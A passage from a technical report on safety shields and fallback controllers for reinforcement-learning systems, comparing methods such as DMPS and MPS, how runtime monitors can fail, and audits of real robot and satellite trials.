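| double-gates | double integrator | 4.5 | 28.3 | 12.7 | 11.5 |
| double-gates+ | double integrator | 24.2 | 239.8 | 13.0 | −0.9 |
| dynamic-obs | differential drive | 105.2 | 144.9 | 7.4 | 6.3 |
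| single-gate | differential drive | 3.1 | 7.4 | 11.5 | 11.4 |
| double-gates | differential drive | 5.5 | 52.5 | 13.1 | 10.9 |
| double-gates+ | differential drive | 18.4 | 106.2 | 13.0 | 8.5 |

On average, DMPS intervened 21 times per episode and MPS 90 times, a reduction of 76%. (The paper's text gives averages of 24.7 and 124.1, which don't match its table.) DMPS received more reward than MPS in seven of the eight tasks and the same in one.

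These differences come from better recoveries and what the network learned as a result, not from the size of the safe set, since both methods use the same fallback program to decide which states are recoverable. In double-gates+ with the double integrator, the MPS shield pushed the robot back out each time it tried to enter the first gate, and in most runs the robot still could not get through by the end of training. Early in training, DMPS took the robot through the gates, but the robot then wandered or got stuck because Q was still inaccurate. As Q improved, the plans improved and the shield intervened less often.

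With MPS, the number of interventions often rose during training. Banerjee and colleagues explain that the network explored less over time and headed more directly for the goal, so the walls blocked it more often. The count therefore rose partly because the network was learning the task's reward.

Of the five tasks without moving obstacles, DMPS did much better than MPS on obstacle and on obstacle2, where the box stands directly in the way (20.2 against −1.8). Planning was unnecessary on the other three, where the ordinary fallback rarely interferes with the task. The two methods tied on both road tasks, and MPS was slightly ahead on mountain-car (85.1 against 81.2).

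### Planning time and the model

DMPS uses Monte Carlo tree search, which tries out action sequences and focuses on the promising ones. With a horizon of 5 and ten sampled actions per state, it examined about 1,000 states and took 0.4 seconds for each intervention. These searches add about 10 seconds to an average episode of double-gates+ with the double integrator, and 42 seconds to one of dynamic-obs with the differential drive.

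This is too slow for many machines. A car at 20 m/s travels 8 m in that time. Banerjee and colleagues' implementation was unoptimized Python on a single processor core, so a faster one is realistic. A strict time limit is also compatible with the proof, because the fallback program can act whenever the planner has not finished. The robot then stays safe but loses some of the performance that planning would have gained.

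When Banerjee and colleagues increased the horizon from 2 to 9 steps, the search effort needed to reach the full depth grew roughly exponentially. They also trained agents with horizons of 1, 5 and 9 on double-gates+. A horizon of 1 gave clearly worse results. The agent with a horizon of 9 learned faster than the one with a horizon of 5, but both reached the same final performance.

The more serious limitation is that DMPS, like the ordinary method, needs a perfect deterministic model. Because its planner maximizes reward, DMPS may also keep the system closer to the edge of the recoverable set than a fallback that retreats would, and a small prediction error does more harm there. Li and Bastani extended the ordinary method to random disturbances, and Banerjee and colleagues believe DMPS could be extended the same way.

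### Enlarging the safe set

A monitor that rejects too many safe actions needs a larger safe set, which a higher-degree invariant or REVEL's repeated updates can provide. In model predictive shielding, the simplest change is to simulate the fallback program for more steps. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* reports that, beyond a certain point, extra steps add computing time but recover hardly any additional states.

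Beyond that point, the fallback program is the limit. *RECREG* formalizes this for systems with random transitions. The states from which a given fallback policy keeps the risk of a violation below ε are always a subset of a maximal set, which contains every state from which the safest possible policy keeps that risk below ε. *RECREG*'s learned fallback attains the maximal set for every ε if training makes it optimal.

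The training objective must penalize a late accident as much as an early one. With an ordinary discount factor of 0.99, an accident 500 steps away would have less than 1% of the weight of an immediate one, so a fallback could score well by merely postponing the accident. *RECREG* therefore uses a form of discounting that gives every violation the same penalty, whenever it happens.

A fallback that does whatever is safest may be useless for the task. This would matter less if the fallback were combined with a planner like the one in DMPS, which would choose among the states the fallback defines as recoverable.

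### The price of the requirement itself

If the most rewarding behaviour is unsafe, an agent with even a perfect shield earns less reward than an unrestricted one. This loss comes from the safety requirement itself, so changing the fallback cannot remove it. The higher reward of unshielded algorithms does not necessarily show that the loss is large, although it is often taken as evidence of this.

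In obstacle2, the results were:

| Method | Return | Violations per episode |
|---|---|---|
| PPO-Lagrangian | 34.1 | 6.42 |
| Constrained Policy Optimization | 33.0 | 0.9 |
| DMPS | 20.2 | 0 |
| TD3 with a penalty for violations | −1.2 | 0 |
| MPS | −1.8 | 0 |

PPO-Lagrangian is a version of PPO that adjusts the weight of its safety penalty during training. Its higher return came from unsafe driving. A violation did not end the episode in these tests, so the robot could enter the forbidden box and still collect the reward at the goal.

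The gap of 14 between PPO-Lagrangian and DMPS also overstates how much return is lost by going around the box. DMPS's five runs averaged 20.2 with a standard deviation of 15.2, so at least one run must have found a safe route worth 27 or more. Going around the box therefore lowers the return by at most about 7, and the rest of the gap comes from runs that learned the task badly. TD3 had no shield and still did no better than MPS, which shows that a large penalty can discourage exploration just as much as a cautious fallback.

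Shielding appears to lose more reward on the cart-pole task with a target speed, from the experiments with the Gaussian process shield. Constrained Policy Optimization scored 152.0 with a safety probability of 98%, while DMPS scored 65.1 and MPS 43.2, both with no safety violations. If the safety probability is the share of safe episodes, the unsafe 2% contributed at most 4 points to the average, because an episode has 200 steps and each earns at most 1 point. The safe episodes must then have averaged at least about 151. Safe behaviour could evidently earn far more than the shielded policies did, so most of the gap is due to the shields or to learning.

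In the eight tasks with moving obstacles, all three unshielded methods had negative average returns. Banerjee and colleagues explain that these agents learned from the heavy penalties to avoid the goal along with the obstacles. The shield made these tasks easier to learn. A shield also helped in one of the experiments in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, where a simulated car earned rewards for driving fast around a circle inside a walled square. This shield, which simulated a learned fallback, prevented every collision, and the agent learned faster and earned more reward than without it. The car could make itself safe by stopping, so its recoverable set was probably large.

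### A fallback that guarantees reaching a goal

A cautious fallback may also never finish the task, even if it is proven safe. *A Universal Policy Wrapper With Guarantees* (Malaniya, Bolychev and Osinenko, 2026) instead starts with a fallback that is proven to bring the system to a set of goal states and keep it there, though inefficiently. The wrapper lets a trained network improve the return without losing this guarantee.

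The wrapper uses the network's critic, which estimates the return from each state, and remembers a reference value. At every step it applies these rules:

1. Inside the goal set, the fallback acts.
2. Elsewhere, if the critic's estimate exceeds the reference value by at least ν, the network acts and the estimate becomes the new reference value.
3. If the estimate is lower than that, the network still acts with probability pλᵗ, where t is the time step and λ is less than 1. Otherwise, the fallback acts.

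The proof relies on the network acting only finitely many times. Each use of the second rule raises the reference value by at least ν, and the critic's value has an upper limit, so this rule can apply only finitely many times. Under the third rule, the network acts at most p/(1 − λ) times on average. After the network's last action, the fallback controls the system permanently and brings it to the goal.

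The guarantee does not put a useful limit on the time needed to reach the goal. In the pendulum experiment, ν was 0.0155 and the critic's upper limit was 0. If the first estimate were −300, the second rule could apply more than 19,000 times, while an episode had only 200 steps. Settings that give the network more control can therefore fail to reach the goal within an episode. With a well-trained network, the most permissive setting brought the pendulum to the goal in 84% of trials.

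A more cautious setting, called Guarded, reached the goal in every trial. It uses p = 1 and a λ chosen so that the third rule lets the network act in about 10% of steps. The table shows its results with well-trained networks over 100 trials per task. In the third task, an underwater vehicle must reach an opening at the surface.

| Task | Return, fallback alone | Return, network alone | Return, Guarded | Goal reached, network alone | Steps with the fallback, Guarded |
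|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | −373 | −341 | −203 | 77% | 84.7% |
| Cart-pole swing-up | −763 | −625 | −481 | 92% | 84.8% |
| Underwater vehicle | −660 | −539 | −498 | 100% | 83.4% |

Combining the network with the fallback gave a higher average return than either controller alone, even though the fallback acted in about 85% of steps. Frequent use of the fallback therefore does not necessarily mean a large loss of return. The benefit depends on the network, however. With a poorly trained one, Guarded still brought the underwater vehicle to the surface every time, but its return was −1,889, far worse than the −660 of the fallback alone.

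Malaniya and colleagues state that the wrapper does not prevent collisions or other violations. It never checks whether an action is dangerous. It needs no model of the environment and takes less than 0.3 milliseconds per step, because the fallback can correct a delay afterwards, but not a collision. The wrapper's proof also assumes that the fallback can reach the goal from every state, which is false if the network can wreck the machine.

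Malaniya and colleagues leave a method that guarantees both safety and reaching the goal to future work. Such a method is straightforward if a single program g never leaves a safe invariant φ and also reaches the goal from every state in φ. A monitor checks the wrapper's chosen action against φ and switches to g when the check fails, which keeps the system safe by the usual induction. The network still acts only finitely often, so g eventually takes over permanently and reaches the goal. A program that drives the train slowly up to its stopping point could serve as g, but a program that only brakes does not meet the conditions.

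## Deploying the pair and checking the safety claim

A supplier's claim that a controller is "provably safe" usually covers only part of the controller's life. The table shows what the proofs in the earlier sections cover in each phase. "Safe" means no violations occur as long as the real machine stays within the worst-case model.

| Shield | During training | Deployed with the shield on | Deployed with the shield removed |
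|---|---|---|---|
| Built after training | no guarantee | safe | no guarantee |
| Static, in place before training | safe | safe | no guarantee |
| Updated during training | safe, if each new program has its proof before it takes over | safe, with the last program and its own invariant | no guarantee |
| Built from a learned model | often no guarantee in the first episodes, then safe if the learned model is accurate | safe if the machine still behaves as it did in the data | no guarantee |

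The last column is the same in every row because the proofs cover the fallback program, not the network. Only a network with its own certificate, like SafeAdapt's, keeps a guarantee without a monitor. A network trained under a shield may also depend on that shield, which people can remove by accident, for example by copying only the network's weights to a new machine. The fallback program should therefore act by default if the monitor crashes or returns no result.

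### How a valid proof can fail to protect

The safety requirement may be incomplete. *The Safe Trusted Autonomy for Responsible Space Program*, by Hobbs, Lyons and colleagues (2025), describes STARS, a US Air Force research programme on neural networks that steer satellites operating near one another. Its engineers derived their safety requirements from a hazard analysis. Besides avoiding collisions, a satellite must keep its battery charged, keep its parts neither too hot nor too cold, and avoid pointing sensitive sensors at the Sun. It must also follow a path that would avoid a collision even if its thrusters lost power. Without this last requirement, a fallback program that relies on the thrusters would be useless when they fail. The formal meaning of the requirements varied between implementations and uses, so an auditor needs to read the formulas as well as the English descriptions.

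The machine may behave in ways the model excludes. In *Real-DRL*, Mao, Cai and Sha (2025) compared controllers for a simulated four-legged robot on uneven ground with unexpected ice. With one earlier fallback design the robot hit an obstacle, and with another it fell, each after two waypoints. With their own fallback it finished the course in 55.5 seconds, or 45.3 seconds when the fallback shared control with a network. When this fallback takes over, it updates its physical model from the latest sensor data and computes a new linear controller with a small safe region.

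Mao and colleagues describe this as assured safety despite "unknown unknowns", but their theorem assumes that the model's error stays within a fixed limit in the region. They add a mechanism that estimates the error and compensates when it exceeds the limit. This mechanism can react only after the error has appeared, which may be too late, as it was for the train on wet rails.

If a disturbance pushes the system out of the invariant, the shield still needs a rule for choosing an action. Könighofer and colleagues suggest either a predefined action, such as braking or landing, or the safest action available. The log should mark these steps separately, because the proof doesn't cover them.

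Sensor errors can defeat a shield even when its model of the physics is correct. In *Demonstrating Reinforcement Learning and Run Time Assurance for Spacecraft Inspection*, Dunlap, Hamilton and colleagues (2024) flew quadrotors that imitated spacecraft on a smaller scale. The shield replaced unsafe commands with the closest safe ones and had to keep the craft at least 10 m from its target, a distance scaled to about 15 cm in the laboratory. To test the shield, they replaced the network with a controller that steered straight at the target.

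In one run, the shield received only simulated positions. The simulated craft stayed outside the limit, but the real quadrotor crossed it. When the shield received the quadrotor's measured position instead, both craft crossed the limit, then hovered near it and did not continue to the target. Dunlap and colleagues conclude that the system was robust to disturbances and needs only minor improvements. That conclusion is fair if a small overshoot is harmless, but the shield failed under the definition of safety used here.

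The remedy is to allow an action only if it is safe in every state consistent with the sensor readings. Suppose the train's speedometer may read 0.5 m/s too low and its position estimate may be off by 2 m. At an indicated 20 m/s, the monitor must require 138.6 m instead of 130.75 m before it allows acceleration. This stricter check doesn't help if the sensor misses an object. Könighofer and colleagues point out that a shield can keep a system out of every state marked "collision" but can't ensure that a vision system classifies objects correctly.

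A correct check can also finish too late. *Space Processor Computation Time Analysis for Reinforcement Learning and Run Time Assurance* (2024) timed several safety filters on a radiation-tolerant processor. One filter used a general nonlinear solver and typically took about 8 ms, but its slowest check took 60 seconds, during which a spacecraft moving at 1 m/s would travel 60 m. A simpler filter that solved a quadratic program took at most 0.42 ms. On a different processor with different code, the simpler filter typically took about 4 ms and once took 148 ms. A timing result is therefore valid only if it was measured on the processor and code that will be used.

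Engineers can allow for short delays by switching early. Mao and colleagues' fallback takes over at the edge of a smaller region inside the safe set, which leaves a buffer for computation, communication and slow motors. For the train, a half-second delay at 20 m/s would use up another 10 m of track.

With rounding errors or software faults, the proof no longer applies to the running code. In the space-processor study, making the nonlinear solver's tolerance ten times stricter raised the typical computing time from about 8 to 14 ms, which makes it tempting to accept less accurate answers. Ordinary programming errors are just as important. In *A Practical Framework for Incremental Testing and Technology Maturation of Spacecraft Autonomy*, Hobbs, Bissonnette and colleagues (2026) report an error in how their software calculated a satellite's pointing commands, which they found only when they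 connected the flight processor to a simulator.

Finally, machines can collide even when each one's safety proof is valid. If the trackside controller mistakenly gives two trains overlapping movement authorities, both can obey their shields and still crash. Modelling other agents as opponents avoids assumptions about their intentions. In simulation, Könighofer and colleagues' drone never hit a second drone modelled as trying to collide with it. But they note that most verification problems are undecidable for distributed systems, so no algorithm can solve every case.

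These failures leave different traces:

| Failure | Sign in the logs | Test before deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Incomplete requirement | harm occurs although every prediction was correct and the monitor accepted every action | compare the formulas with a hazard analysis and past accidents |
| Behaviour outside the model | the next state lies outside the predicted set | vary load and friction, and push the machine |
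| Sensor error or hidden state | often none, unless an independent sensor disagrees | give the monitor biased, noisy and frozen readings |
| Delay | too much time passes between a reading and the resulting action | time the final code on the final processor under heavy load |
| Rounding or software fault | a recalculation gives a different verdict from the logged one | replay recorded states through a separate, exact implementation |
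| Other agents | each machine's log looks normal, but the combined logs show a conflict | simulate hostile opponents and several shielded machines together |

### Safety limits that change during operation

The proofs so far assume a fixed set of unsafe states, but a robot in an unfamiliar building discovers obstacles as it moves. Corsi, Mallik and colleagues (2025) address this problem in *Efficient Dynamic Shielding for Parametric Safety Specifications*. Their robot sees only a square area around itself, which on their coarsest grid has 400 cells that could each contain an obstacle. Preparing a shield for every arrangement of obstacles would take 2⁴⁰⁰ calculations, and computing each new shield from scratch would be slow.

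They instead compute one shield per cell in advance and combine the relevant ones when the robot detects obstacles. An action is allowed only if all of these shields allow it. This can leave a state with no allowed action, for example when the robot is approaching two obstacles and one shield allows only a right turn while the other allows only a left turn. The algorithm removes such states with the same backward marking used for the water tank.

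The robot also has to switch safely from one shield to the next. Corsi and colleagues treat everything beyond the visible area as unsafe, so each shield keeps the robot within space it has already seen to be clear. At every step, the system computes a shield for the new view. It adopts this shield only if the robot's current state is in the new shield's safe set, and otherwise keeps the old one. The old shield remains valid because it never relied on unseen space. The proof assumes that all obstacles are stationary, so it no longer applies if a person walks into the area.

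The simulated tests covered 70 random navigation problems for each of three grid sizes, and the robot sometimes got stuck. Preparing the shields took between 3 and 19 minutes. Combining them took from a fraction of a second to a few seconds per step on average, up to five times faster than building a new shield from scratch. But the simulated robot chose an action every 0.1 seconds, so a real robot would often have to move before the new shield was ready. The old shield could protect it in the meantime, as long as the system checks the new shield against the robot's state when it switches.

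The handover rule works because the old shield already allowed for obstacles it couldn't see. Tightening a limit without such preparation can be dangerous. Suppose a train travelling at 20 m/s has 120 m of movement authority left, and the trackside controller shortens it by 30 m. The train needs 100 m to stop but now has only 90 m. Keeping the old shield ensures only that the train stops before the old limit, so it could still hit an obstacle at the new one. A railway therefore has to check that a train can stop within the shorter distance before reducing its authority.

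In the STARS prototype, human operators can also rank safety constraints, change their values and switch them off. STARS leaves tests of the interface's effectiveness to future work. A system that allows such changes should check each one against the current state, as REVEL must when it replaces a shield, and record who made the change.

### Trials on real machines

Hobbs, Bissonnette and colleagues tested a reinforcement-learning controller in orbit on a CubeSat, a type of small satellite. A neural network chose where to point a sensor, which had to stay within 30° of a target direction and at least 45° away from the Sun. Before the flight, the team ran thousands of simple simulations, ten tests with the flight processor, and eight that also included a copy of the satellite's attitude control board. The processor tests revealed faulty pointing commands and showed that the network was issuing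 commands too often for the satellite to settle between manoeuvres.

In orbit, the satellite kept the required distance from the Sun throughout the test. After about 1,250 seconds, it correctly stopped pointing at the target because the Sun had come too close. The team also used a statistical model to predict, from the network's internal activity, whether it would meet its requirements. The model's forecast began to fall about 350 seconds before the satellite lost the target.

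The flight offers evidence for the network and the test programme, since simulations with the flight's actual starting conditions closely matched the measurements. Hobbs and colleagues leave the analysis of the shield's performance to later work, so the flight offers little evidence about it. A buyer would want to know how often the shield intervened and whether anyone had tested it with a controller that deliberately pointed at the Sun.

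Mao and colleagues trained a network in a simulator at 0.6 m/s, then continued training it on a real four-legged robot at 0.35 m/s in 15-second episodes. The version with a fallback stayed within the safety limits on the robot, while a comparison network, also trained in simulation, violated them. After 20 episodes, or five minutes, they switched the fallback off, and the network had learned to stay safe without it in the demonstrated run.

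They then subjected the robot to disturbances that were absent from the network's training, including kicks, sudden loads of about 1.8 kg and a fault that interrupted the computer's service. The fallback kept the robot safe in all three combinations they tried. *Simplex-enabled Safe Continual Learning Machine* (2024) similarly reports that a real quadruped stayed safe with the fallback in every episode selected for comparison, but that continued learning without it was not reliably safe.

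These trials show that a network can learn on a real robot under a fallback's protection. The published evidence is mostly plots and videos of selected runs, so it doesn't give a failure rate. It also doesn't show how the robot would cope with a harder kick.

### One audit from start to finish

*The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, by Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), gives enough detail for an audit. One of their test systems is a Furuta pendulum, a rod that a motor balances by turning a horizontal arm. A small neural network normally controls the motor, and a linear controller serves as the fallback program. Nesti and colleagues don't claim to have a complete proof of safety. The purpose of the audit is to find what would be missing from the proof if a supplier sold this system as provably safe.

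The safety requirement is that the rod must stay balanced. Nesti and colleagues define the safe region as the states from which the fallback program eventually brings the rod upright. This definition does not limit how far the arm may swing in the process, which matters if a person's hand is nearby. An auditor would ask for explicit limits on the arm's angle and speed.

**Model.** The team varied the parameters in the pendulum's equations by 5%. They also showed the fallback program recovering from a strong push. But they don't state the largest push the safe region is meant to withstand, so one recovery doesn't show which pushes are safe.

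The team approximated the safe region with an ellipsoid, the set of states whose "instability index" is below 1. They then simulated the fallback program from many points on the ellipsoid's boundary and found no failures, though they acknowledge that this is not an absolute guarantee. A sum-of-squares certificate, like the one Bastani used for the cart-pole, could replace these simulations with a proof for a polynomial model, but it would still need a bound on that model's error.

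**Monitor.** The fallback program takes over when the index reaches 1 and returns control when it falls below 0.1. The gap between these thresholds prevents rapid switching. But the monitor checks the current state, not the state that the network's next command would produce, so a single bad command could take the pendulum out of the ellipsoid, and possibly beyond recovery, before the monitor reacts. Nesti and colleagues recognized this problem but ignored it because computing time was short and it never occurred in their experiments.

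A one-step prediction may be fast enough. Computing the index took less than 0.4 microseconds, and a linear prediction for four state variables needs a similar amount of arithmetic. The monitor would also need a margin to cover the prediction's error.

The control loop runs every 4 ms. In 10,000 measurements, the longest time for a complete exchange with the network was 3.976 ms, only 24 microseconds below the limit. At one measurement per loop, the measurements cover 40 seconds of operation, so a longer run could easily include a missed deadline.

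The design runs the network under Linux in one virtual machine and the fallback program, monitor, sensors and motor control in another. The monitor checks whether the network's output is recent and can switch to the fallback program if it isn't, so a late output reduces performance but doesn't necessarily make the system unsafe. An auditor should measure the second virtual machine's worst-case time separately, since safety depends on it.

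**Intervention log.** The system chooses a new motor command every 4 ms but sends its status to a computer only every 10 ms. A log of these status messages would probably show most interventions, because the fallback program keeps control until the index has fallen a long way, but it can lack the exact command that caused the intervention. An auditor needs a record, at every control step, of the measured state, both controllers' commands, the monitor's verdict and the time of each.

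The log should also give the reason for each intervention. The STARS interface includes a mock-up of a timeline that names the constraint involved. In the pendulum's log, many interventions for late answers would suggest a problem with the computer, while many for a high index would suggest a problem with the network or outside disturbances. If the log shows no interventions, the network may be behaving well or the monitor may have stopped working. Sending the shield a deliberately unsafe command in a controlled test, as Dunlap and colleagues did, shows which is the case.

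The pendulum is a carefully isolated and tested Simplex system, but it is not provably safe. That would require explicit limits, a bound on disturbances, a proof for the ellipsoid and a monitor that checks the next state.

### Fallbacks for general AI systems

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple et al., 2024) proposes a similar approach for AI systems in general. It has three parts: a world model that describes mathematically how the system affects its surroundings, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that proves the system meets the specification under that model. A shield is a small example of this approach, with P# as the world model and U as the specification.

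For a train, the model of the environment and the definition of safety are both short. For an AI agent that writes software and sends messages, nobody has a model that covers everything people and computers might do in response. A worst-case model would have to include the possibility that almost any message leads to serious harm, so the monitor would reject nearly everything. Nobody has a formal definition of harm either. A program can check whether a train has passed a point, but not whether a message will manipulate its reader.

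The choice of fallback is also unclear. Stopping is safe for a train that has braked in time, but an agent that stops halfway through moving a hospital's records could leave doctors without them. Verified fallbacks are more realistic for narrow parts of an agent's work where the software can read the exact state. For example, a monitor could enforce a fixed spending budget, with the fallback of refusing any payment that would exceed it, although this would not show that the purchases were harmless.
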